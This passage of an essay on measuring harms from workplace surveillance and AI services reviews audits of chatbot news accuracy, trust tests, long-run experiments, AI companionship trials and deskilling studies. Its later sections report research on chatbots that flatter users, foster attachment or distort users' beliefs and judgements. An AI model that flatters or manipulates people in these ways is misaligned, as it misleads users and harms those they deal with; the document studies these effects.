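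| 5 | Stated concern | Lasts if people are resigned, fades if they have adapted | Depends on wording and on who agrees to answer |
| 6 | General satisfaction | Likely to return to its old level | Mixes surveillance with pay, health and everything else |

Self-censorship ranks below avoidance because it is harder to count. In a 2013 survey by the writers' organisation PEN, which Penney cites, 28 per cent of American writers said they had curtailed or avoided certain online activities because they feared surveillance. The survey relied on self-reports, and a writer who dropped a subject long ago may no longer think of it as something she avoids.

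The first thing to measure is how much surveillance the delivery company can do, which is fairly easy to test. Hartzog and colleagues point out that watching people takes time, money and labour, and that this protects their privacy. The company could set its dispatchers the same task every year, such as finding out everywhere a particular driver stopped on a day last month. This might take two hours with paper records and one minute with the cameras and tracking software. In 100 hours, the dispatchers could then check 6,000 days of driving instead of 50. That figure stays the same even if drivers no longer mind being watched.

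To find out whether the extra capacity does harm, the company needs to know what drivers have stopped doing. It should track activities that are lawful and worth protecting, since a fall in phone use at the wheel would be a success. It also mustn't use more surveillance of drivers to collect this data. It could, for example, ask the union how many calls its advice line receives from each depot, without callers' names.

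Suppose the depot with cameras and the depot without them have the same number of drivers, and each depot made 30 calls a month before the cameras arrived. In the third year, the depot with cameras makes 18 calls a month and the other makes 27. Calls have fallen by 40 per cent at the watched depot, but they have also fallen by 10 per cent at the unwatched one, so something other than the cameras probably accounts for part of the drop. The watched drivers now make a third fewer calls than the unwatched drivers. If workshop and payroll records show similar problems at both depots, the cameras are a likely reason for the difference.

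The company should make the same comparison separately for drivers who joined after the cameras. These drivers may truthfully say that they haven't stopped doing anything, because they have always worked under a camera. If they ring the union half as often as new drivers at the other depot, the cameras may be deterring them from calls they never got into the habit of making.

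## Measure information quality by audits and long experiments

A driver can at least see the camera in her van. Suppose the delivery company also gives its drivers a chatbot that answers questions about their terms of work. A driver asks how long her lunch break should be, and it answers 20 minutes, but her contract gives her 30. She rates the answer five stars because it is quick, clear and friendly, and she loses ten minutes of her break each day. She would need to know the right answer to notice the mistake, and she asked because she didn't know it.

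About half of US adults who get news from chatbots say they have come across information they believed was inaccurate, and about a third struggle to tell what is true, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). But people can report only the errors they suspect. If the share reporting inaccuracies rose from half to two-thirds, the answers might have got worse, or readers might have got better at spotting mistakes.

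Many users don't check AI answers closely. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a survey in nine countries in which 75 per cent of people who used AI for factual questions trusted the answers. Only 21 per cent said they used AI because it was more reliable than other sources, while 64 per cent wanted a faster and easier answer. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. People who use AI for information also told Simon and his colleagues that they now use search engines and news sites less, so they have fewer chances to come across accounts that contradict the chatbot. User approval is also a poor measure of information quality, since users sometimes rate highly conversations in which an AI has distorted their view of things.

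### Check the answers themselves

An audit avoids this problem by having someone else check a sample of what people receive against the evidence. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) reports an audit by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the BBC and other public broadcasters, 22 in all, from 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They assessed each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a viewpoint missing from the source. They counted an inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

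The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Some were obvious, as when three of the four assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death. Most readers would miss others, as when Perplexity told one broadcaster that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, which the law doesn't regulate.

In the audit, 45 per cent of answers had significant problems, but poor sourcing affected 31 per cent and inaccuracy only 20 per cent, so many of the faulty answers may have had their facts right. Gemini also raised the overall rate, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with about 34 per cent for the other three products. The audit gave all four roughly equal weight, although people use some of them far more than others.

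Comparing audit rounds is harder. The BBC had run a similar audit six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own sample fell from 51 to 37 per cent. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, a simple 95 per cent confidence interval for that fall runs from about 6 to 22 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in inaccurate answers, from 31 to 25 per cent, could be due to chance.

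But the BBC's two rounds differed in method as well as date. The first used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, which probably made the improvement look smaller. The broadcasters also had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants. That would make the improvement look larger. Nobody can tell which effect was stronger without running both sets of questions on both versions.

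The journalists' standards can differ as well. DW, the German international broadcaster, found significant problems in 53 per cent of its answers, which could mean that it received worse answers or that its journalists were stricter. If every broadcaster had also graded one shared batch, the organisers could have told which was true. Project teams later checked each significant problem the journalists had flagged. This removes false alarms but does less to find errors that the journalists missed, so the true rates may be higher. As errors become rarer, graders may also start to flag milder ones, as people did with the blue dots. Future rounds should include some old answers for the journalists to grade again.

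The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Developers have updated the assistants since the 2025 research, so the 45 per cent figure is best treated as a baseline for mid-2025.

### When the answers are multiple choice

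*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, used a different method. It tested six chatbots for two weeks in February 2026 on 2,100 questions drawn from that day's BBC news in six languages. Each question had five possible answers, and a program marked the choice. The chatbots were right 88 per cent of the time on average, and the best was right 96 per cent of the time. In Hindi the average was only 79 per cent, mostly because the chatbots failed to find the right Hindi article and often answered from English sources instead.

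This 88 per cent and the EBU's 45 measure different things, so they don't show that assistants nearly solved the problem in nine months. A multiple-choice mark ignores missing context and bad sourcing, and the options help assistants answer correctly. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without options. Accuracy fell from 87 per cent to about 71 per cent without them, as graded by three language models. The graders agreed closely, but a researcher who uses such graders every year has to keep the same versions or have new ones re-mark old answers.

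Even a multiple-choice mark depends on judgement. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7 per cent, but a chatbot found an English source that gave 10 to 12 per cent, and its answer was marked wrong. Suzgun and colleagues accept that such answers can be defensible as general knowledge. In another 137 cases, about 9 per cent of all errors, the chatbot had found the right information but gave its answer in a form the scoring program couldn't read. If next year's chatbots follow formatting instructions better, their scores will rise a little even if they find the right information no more often.

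Real users also get details wrong in their questions. Over four days, Suzgun and colleagues inserted one subtle falsehood into each question about US and Canadian news. The four chatbots they tested this way scored 19 to 70 per cent, down from 88 to 96 per cent on normal questions.

The quality of the answers people get depends partly on how they ask. Suppose an assistant answers 90 per cent of sound questions correctly, but only 20 per cent of those with a false premise. If one question in ten has a false premise, users get a right answer 83 per cent of the time. If users grow careless and the share rises to one in five, the figure falls to 76 per cent, but an audit of only sound questions would still give 90 per cent. Auditors should therefore draw questions from what users type, with their permission, and refresh part of the set each year.

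Asking a second chatbot is a weak check because both may give the same wrong answer. Suzgun and colleagues found similar wrong substitutions in products from all four companies they tested.

### How much of the web a machine wrote

Audits can also cover the text that people and assistants draw on. Estimates of how much of it is machine-made vary widely.

| Estimate | Pages covered | Share with signs of AI writing |
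|---|---|---|
| Chavda | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| The same study, as reported by Constantin | Pages published since ChatGPT's launch | More than a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages of any age, August 2026 | 33% |

The first figure comes from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda et al., 2026), for which the Pew Research Center ran 10,000 pages through a program that looks for patterns typical of AI writing. *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (Constantin, 2026) gives the higher figure for newer pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) draws on a sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. Pew and Visokay and colleagues used the same web archive and the same main detector, yet their figures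 for English pages of any age differ threefold. They probably set the detector differently and counted different things, since Pew looked for "substantial" editing and Visokay and colleagues left out very short pages.

Visokay and colleagues also corrected for the detector's mistakes. The basic idea is simple. Let p be the true share of machine-made pages, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. Then

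flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

and so

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

To find f, they ran the detector on pages archived before 2022, when people had written almost everything on the web. The detector wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of pages that mixed English with another language. On labelled samples of machine-written text, it caught about 73 per cent in English but only 36 per cent in other languages.

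These error rates can drift. Suppose a third of pages are machine-made, and the detector catches 72.5 per cent of them and wrongly flags 4.5 per cent of the rest. It will flag about 27 per cent of all pages. If newer models write more like people and the detector catches only half of their pages, it will flag about 20 per cent. An analyst who hasn't retested it will report a decline even though the share of machine-made pages hasn't changed. Testing the detector on the old archive can't reveal this problem, because the archive contains only human writing. The analyst needs fresh samples from current models every year.

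The machine-made share of all text can also rise while the share of new text stays flat. Visokay and colleagues cite work by the firm Graphite, which found that the AI-written share of newly published English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Over about the same period, the machine-made share of all pages rose by 8 percentage points a year. For example, a web of 100 pages, 10 of them machine-made, might gain 20 pages a year, half of them machine-made. The machine-made share of new pages would stay at 50 per cent, but the share of all pages would rise from 10 to 17 per cent in the first year and to 21 per cent in the second.

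None of these figures measures how much machine-made text people read. The share of such text was 27.5 per cent on the least-linked sites, which include small businesses and personal pages, but 11.6 per cent on the most-linked sites and about 6 per cent on US government and university sites. The figures also do not measure harm, because both machines and people can write accurate or false pages. They are most useful for deciding which sites to fact-check.

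### Test what people know and what they trust

An audit can find that 10 per cent of answers are wrong, but researchers have to test users to learn how many people believed those answers.

A news-knowledge test gives people statements about recent events, some of them false, and asks which are true. It should offer "don't know" as an answer, because ignorance and false belief are different harms. Two groups could both get 60 per cent right, while one admits it doesn't know the rest and the other is confidently wrong. The news changes every month, so this month's quiz may be harder than last month's. To account for this, researchers can give the same quiz in the same week to a holdout group that doesn't use the AI service. To compare one year with another, they can add questions whose answers don't change, such as how long a prescription lasts. They also have to stop people from asking a chatbot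 for the answers.

A trust test shows people a mixture of right and wrong answers and asks which they would rely on. Average trust doesn't show how well they can tell the two apart. The survey Simon describes found that 75 per cent of users trusted AI's factual answers, and chatbots answered about 71 per cent of questions correctly without multiple-choice options. These figures come from different studies, but suppose they described the same people and the same 100 answers. Average trust would then be close to accuracy. If users trusted 75 per cent of right and wrong answers alike, they would believe 22 of the 29 wrong ones. If they trusted 90 per cent of the right answers and 38 per cent of the wrong ones, average trust would still be 75 per cent, but they would believe only 11 of the wrong ones.

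Researchers should therefore report the difference between trust in right answers and trust in wrong ones. That difference may shrink as systems improve, because people get little practice at spotting errors when they are rare. Suzgun and colleagues similarly argue that a system that fails 5 per cent of the time encourages people to rely on it more than one that fails 30 per cent.

### Leave the change in place for months

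Audits and tests measure a service's quality at one moment. To find out how a worse service affects people over time, a company has to give it to a random group and track the results. The best examples are experiments that vary the amount of advertising, which makes a service slightly worse.

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018) describes a trial in which Pandora, an American internet radio service, randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to hear different numbers of adverts and kept them in their groups for 21 months. The group with the most adverts heard more than twice as many per hour as the group with the fewest. People who heard more adverts listened less and were more likely to stop altogether. The long-run effect was about three times as large as the effect after one month.

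The gap grew, whereas it would have shrunk if listeners had simply got used to the adverts. It may have grown because people take time to break a habit or find another service. A satisfaction survey could easily have missed this. Suppose 100 listeners rate a service 7 on average, and the 20 unhappiest, who rate it 4, then leave. The average rating rises to 7.75 because the service has driven them away.

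A growing gap still doesn't show whether the service itself is having a larger effect or the people using it have changed. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, developed a way to separate the two at Google. They wanted to know whether people who see poor adverts learn to ignore adverts in general. One group of users sees a changed page for some months while another sees the usual page, and then both see the same page:

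during the trial: gap = immediate effect + learned effect

after the trial: gap = learned effect

The pages are identical after the trial, so any gap that remains must come from what users have learned. In a second version, Google tracked the learning as it happened by comparing people who saw the change continuously with people picked afresh each day, who had little chance to learn. The researchers found that people's willingness to click on adverts depended on the quality of the adverts they had seen before. Google used the results to justify halving the number of adverts on its mobile search pages.

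The maker of an answer service could use the same method to see whether users learn to check its answers. It should give a random group more accurate answers than usual, since deliberately giving people worse ones would be hard to defend. Suppose users of the ordinary version open a source for 24 per cent of answers, and users of the better version for 18 per cent. After three months both groups get the better version, and the first group's rate falls to 22 per cent while the second's stays at 18. The remaining four-point gap is a learned habit of checking, and the other two points were a response to the answers users were getting at the time. If the groups never differed, users probably hadn't noticed that one version made more mistakes. Researchers have to measure soon after the switch, because the habit may fade.

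### Nine years without adverts

A longer trial gave a different result from Pandora's. Facebook has kept a random 0.5 per cent of its users free of adverts for years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used nine years of this trial to test whether people without adverts valued Facebook more. They measured willingness to accept by offering more than 53,000 users real money to give up Facebook for a time. The median price was about $32 a month, and they found no significant difference between users who saw adverts and those who didn't.

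Adverts on Facebook may hardly bother people, because they can scroll past them, unlike adverts on the radio. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that some users may find the adverts useful. Users may also have adapted to the adverts, or may be judging Facebook against a baseline that has always included them. The trial can't separate these explanations, because they all predict the same price.

The two trials also measured different things. Pandora counted how much people listened, while the Facebook researchers asked people what the whole service was worth to them, which makes a small loss hard to detect. The Facebook study could reliably detect only differences of about $3.18 a month or more, which is 10 per cent of the median. It could have missed a loss of $2 a month, which would come to $2.4 billion a year across 100 million users. It would also have missed anyone who had left because of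 the adverts, since the researchers recruited people who still used Facebook.

Neither method would detect a wrong answer that the user believes. People can respond to adverts because adverts annoy them, but the driver who believed the chatbot's wrong answer about lunch breaks would keep using it just as often and would want just as much money to give it up. Researchers running a long trial of an answer service therefore need to test both groups' knowledge as well as record how much they use the service.

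### Take the service away

In a withdrawal test of social media, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*) paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Compared with people who stayed on, those who left knew less about recent news (by about 0.19 standard deviations), reported slightly higher wellbeing (by about 0.09), and held less polarised political views.

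Researchers would conclude that Facebook harmed its users if they measured only wellbeing, but that it helped them if they measured only news knowledge. Both effects are real, so researchers need to choose a standard of harm in advance to weigh one against the other.

A larger experiment before the 2020 election had a less clear effect on knowledge. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) studied about 35,000 users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for six weeks. Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on overall knowledge. Secondary analyses suggested that people who left knew less general news but may also have believed less misinformation. These effects can cancel out in a single score, which is another reason to report ignorance and false belief separately. A later paper on the same experiment found that leaving Facebook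 improved people's emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by about 0.04.

In these experiments, someone who quits a service for six weeks does so alone, while her friends and news sources carry on as before. The results therefore can't show what would happen if a whole country stopped using the service, or if the service had never existed.

### A price depends on habit and on other people

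In the 2018 experiment, people who had spent four weeks away from Facebook valued it less than people who had stayed, and used it less for weeks afterwards. Since Facebook was the same for both groups, part of the price people named at the start reflected habit or an overestimate of how hard it would be to do without it. Prices from regular users of an AI service will probably be too high for the same reason. Researchers should ask again after a withdrawal test, when people know what they would be giving up.

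The value people put on a service also depends on whether they already have it. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave some people a mug and found that they wanted about twice as much to sell it as others would pay to buy one. Similarly, someone who has an AI assistant may ask for $40 a month to give it up, while someone who has never had one would pay only $20. As more people start with the service, the average value they report rises even if the service doesn't improve. The reverse applies to things people have already lost. A reader who grew up with a good local newspaper might have wanted a large sum to give it up, but her daughter, who never had one, may offer little to bring it back.

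Prices also depend on what everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American students about leaving TikTok and Instagram for four weeks. Users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while other students stayed. But they would pay an average of $28 to have all students, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.

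The usual question about giving up a service would therefore have shown a large benefit from products that many students wished didn't exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a trap. Each student stays because being the only one not using the product would be worse, and fear of missing out seems to be a large part of the reason. The amounts may not apply to older people, and students may have found it hard to picture a campus without TikTok. But the two answers have opposite signs, and a modest error in either wouldn't change that.

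AI may create the same trap without a social network. The German pupils who kept using ChatGPT for schoolwork because abstaining meant falling behind would probably have asked for a lot of money to give it up alone. Some might have paid for the whole class to stop. Researchers valuing an AI service should ask people how much money they would accept to give it up alone, and how much they would pay or accept for a named group, such as their class or office, to stop together.

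### Choose the measure by the failure

An answer service can fail its users in different ways, and each calls for a different measure.

| What has gone wrong | Measure | Sign of the failure | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers have become less accurate | Audit | More errors than before, when the same graders mark old and new answers together | Questions that are easier than the ones users ask |
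| Users believe wrong answers | Knowledge and trust tests | Users trust wrong answers nearly as often as right ones | An average trust score that happens to match accuracy |
| Users know less than they would without the service | Holdout group that takes the same quiz | The holdout group scores higher | People in the holdout group start using another assistant |
| A worse service is slowly driving people away | Long trial with random groups | The gap in use grows from month to month | Ratings from the people who stayed |
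| People use it only because others do | Two valuations | They want payment to leave alone but would pay for everyone to leave | Asking only about leaving alone |

An organisation that can afford only one of these should start with the audit, because it can catch errors before anyone has been misled for long and needs nothing from users except a sample of their questions. The delivery company could have a union representative and a payroll employee check 200 of the chatbot's answers against the contract every quarter. If 20 are wrong, the company should correct them and then test whether drivers believed them.

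The holdout group is still needed even if the chatbot does well in an audit. Suppose the chatbot gets 95 per cent of answers right, but drivers who use it stop reading the monthly notice about changes to their contract. They may end up knowing less than drivers without the chatbot, because they never ask about changes they haven't heard of. An auditor who checks only the chatbot's answers would miss this.

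Valuation is the weakest of these measures for information quality, and it can be misleading. If the company closes its payroll helpline, drivers will want more money to give up the chatbot because they have nowhere else to ask, even though its answers are no better.

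## Measure lost autonomy by what people can do and decide without the AI

Suppose the drivers go from asking the delivery company's chatbot for facts about their contracts to having it plan their routes, write their messages to dispatchers and advise them on whether to take an extra shift. They give it a thumbs up nine times out of ten. These ratings show that drivers like the help, but not whether a driver could still plan the route, write the message or decide about the shift by herself.

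### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

Approval and attachment can move in opposite directions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model more or less relationship-seeking with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to its internal activity. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and took a friend's interest in the user, while the least was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions and to conversations about either personal matters or UK politics.

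After every conversation, people rated the model from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. People had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging, at about the same rate. They rated the two kinds as equally helpful.

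Each Friday, people also rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, a feeling the researchers call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose faster over the month. People also felt less and less understood by the AI. A developer who tracked only how engaging people found the product would have seen its appeal fade but missed their growing attachment to it.

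Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it may reflect the coming loss more than a steadily deepening bond. A mid-month survey would have found little of it. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent did. But they were about as likely to say goodbye to the relationship-avoiding versions as to the others, so some may just have been polite.

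Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend for each person. For 23 per cent of them, distress rose while liking fell, so they wanted the AI more while enjoying it less. This figure alone is weaker evidence of dependency than it sounds, because liking fell for 41 per cent of people and distress rose for 68 per cent, so 28 per cent would show both if the two trends were unrelated. Comparing versions of the AI is more informative. Relationship-seeking AI produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also personal.

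Relationship-seeking made no discernible difference to people's emotional or social health. For emotional health, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out an average effect even as small as that of quitting Facebook for four weeks. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

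Four weeks can't show whether the attachment would have kept growing or faded as the enjoyment did. Some harms would take longer to appear, such as friendships that people never form because they spend their evenings with a chatbot. The researchers paid people to come back and kept the conversations short, so the trial couldn't show who would have stayed too long by choice. It also didn't test what people could do without the AI, which matters because someone can miss a chatbot badly and still run their own life.

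First impressions of a chatbot are poor predictors of later opinions, even among people who already have an AI companion. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 such people talked to a generic chatbot once a week. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but by the third week their views of the two had begun to converge. A company that tests a new assistant in a single session will learn little about how people will regard it a month later.

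### Harm that users can recognise and harm they can't

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used Claude itself to identify conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements with the AI's, or lead her to act against her own values. In checks against human graders, more than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one step of theirs on a four-step severity scale.

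Severe risk was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. An average over all conversations could therefore fall just because more programmers had signed up.

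Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs and, in many cases, acted on them. Approval was well below average where users had acted on the AI's value judgements or its scripts. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the AI had written and immediately regretted it, with typical comments such as "it wasn't me".

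A user's approval can register a harm only if the user can still recognise the harm after it happens. A woman who sends such a message can compare it with what she would have said herself and see how the other person takes it. The AI has led her to do something she dislikes, but she can still judge it by her own standards. Someone who comes to believe, with the AI's encouragement, that his neighbours are spying on him no longer has a sound standard for judging the AI's advice. As far as he can tell, the AI was right when nobody else would listen, so he gives it a thumbs up.

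The contrast arises partly because the researchers identified borrowed judgements and scripts largely by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice naturally rate it badly. Users who sent a script and never regretted it, or regretted it a week later, don't appear in the low-rated group. So the data don't show that people usually notice when an AI's words have replaced their own. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are harder to attribute to the study's method, and they are enough to show that users can approve of a system that causes this kind of harm. The delivery company could reduce the selection problem by asking drivers a month later whether they would send the same message again.

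In the rated sample, the share of risky conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. The cause is unclear. The AI may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

Experiments avoid that difficulty by randomly assigning people to different AIs. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Half talked to a flattering version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and half to a version that didn't flatter. On a 7-point scale, the flattered group rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's answers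 9 per cent better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in *Science*, and find that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. Nobody could check who had been in the wrong in the private quarrels that people discussed with the AI. But the two groups being compared had similar quarrels on average, so the AI's manner, not the facts, moved people's judgements. The other party to the quarrel may bear much of the harm, and never rates the conversation. People were asked straight after the conversation what they intended to do, and some may have apologised the next day anyway.

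*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that flattery from an AI made dealing with other people feel like harder work. Some participants talked to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, while others talked to no AI. One possible reason for the effect is that users' baseline shifts, and they come to judge their friends' patience against that of a machine that always agrees. Ratings of the AI would miss this harm because it affects how users feel about other people.

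### Take the AI away and test the skill

Withdrawal tests measure what people can do without the AI, whatever they think of it. In a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025), high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then worked without it. According to the summary in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), students with unrestricted access did better in practice than students without AI, but worse once they had to work alone. A version designed as a tutor, with built-in limits on how it helped, avoided most of the harm.

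This is a loss of learning rather than a loss of skill, because the students may never have learned the mathematics they failed to show. An experienced driver who can no longer read a map has lost a skill she had. Researchers need a comparison group that practised without AI to detect either kind of loss, and they also need a score from before the AI arrived to detect a loss of skill.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) show how much the design of such a test matters. In their first experiment, some people worked through 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers, and others worked through them without an assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent,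 while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. Almost anyone could pass this check with the AI's help. It removed 26 per cent of the people working alone but only 3 per cent of those with AI, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before the AI appeared and used that score to decide whom to exclude. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with rates of 71 and 77 per cent. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

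A fall of 6 points after 15 minutes is still notable, but it may not last, and irritation at losing the assistant may explain some of it. How people used the AI also seemed to matter. The 61 per cent who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about as many as people who had worked alone. Because people chose how to use the AI, those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with, although their scores beforehand were similar.

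Performance with AI can lead people and their employers to overestimate what those people can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's results on logic puzzles with AI help consistently overstated their later results without it. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker players may have been more likely to ask.

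The delivery company can measure this kind of overconfidence by asking each driver, before an unaided test, how many of ten routes she expects to plan correctly. Suppose drivers predicted 8 and managed 8 before they had the chatbot, but in the third year they predict 8 and manage 6. They have lost skill and don't know it, so neither complaints nor a survey about their skills would reveal the loss. If they instead predict 6 and manage 6, they have lost as much skill but know it and can allow for it.

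*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that found an immediate benefit from assistance and no later loss of skill. None of the short experiments the paper reviews establishes that skill loss is permanent.

### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work.

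Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, when the same doctors were using it for some of their patients. The 19 doctors, who had an average of 28 years' experience, found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Zhou (2025) reviews the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

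The study compared two periods without random assignment, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Zhou notes that the patients differed, that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and that it isn't clear how patients came to have an examination without AI. But the change in the share of women, which fell from 62 to 55 per cent by Zhou's figures, should have raised the detection rate slightly, because men are more likely to have adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that comparing three-month periods can pick up seasonal changes.

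*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further objection, that other measures of detection did not fall significantly, which would be odd if skill had declined. But the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, and the main detection rate fell by about the same proportion, a fifth. The fall in adenomas per examination could be due to chance, but it is hardly evidence against the fall in the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas didn't change, which is better news for patients, but they are so uncommon that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

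In reply to their critics, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since found a different result in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

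| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp without the AI afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland the ratio was 0.69, so the Norwegian trial makes a lasting loss of that size unlikely. It can't rule out a smaller loss, or one confined to growths under 5 millimetres, which it didn't count. The inexperienced doctors had also gained well over a year's practice, so they might have improved more if they had never used AI.

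The two studies also tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Each doctor in the Norwegian trial was meant to do at least 100 examinations in the final phase, and an average over all of them could miss poor performance in the first week. A hospital should give more weight to the Norwegian result when deciding whether AI does permanent damage. To prepare for an AI failure, it should look at the Polish result and record each doctor's first ten unaided examinations separately.

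*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a "reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues report that unaided detection rates in the study didn't decline after AI arrived. But the study lasted three years, long enough that doctors' ordinary improvement could have masked some loss of skill.

### When an unused skill is no loss

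A doctor might reply that losing a skill doesn't matter if the AI is always available. Few people miss being able to do long division. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, argues that doctors may be reallocating their skill. While the AI looks for polyps, they can focus more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. Sharma and colleagues similarly count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values.

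This argument seems right, as it did for the woman who relied on GPS, but it assumes that the tool works, that someone will notice when it is wrong, and that the user can give it up if she wants to. Researchers can check all three assumptions.

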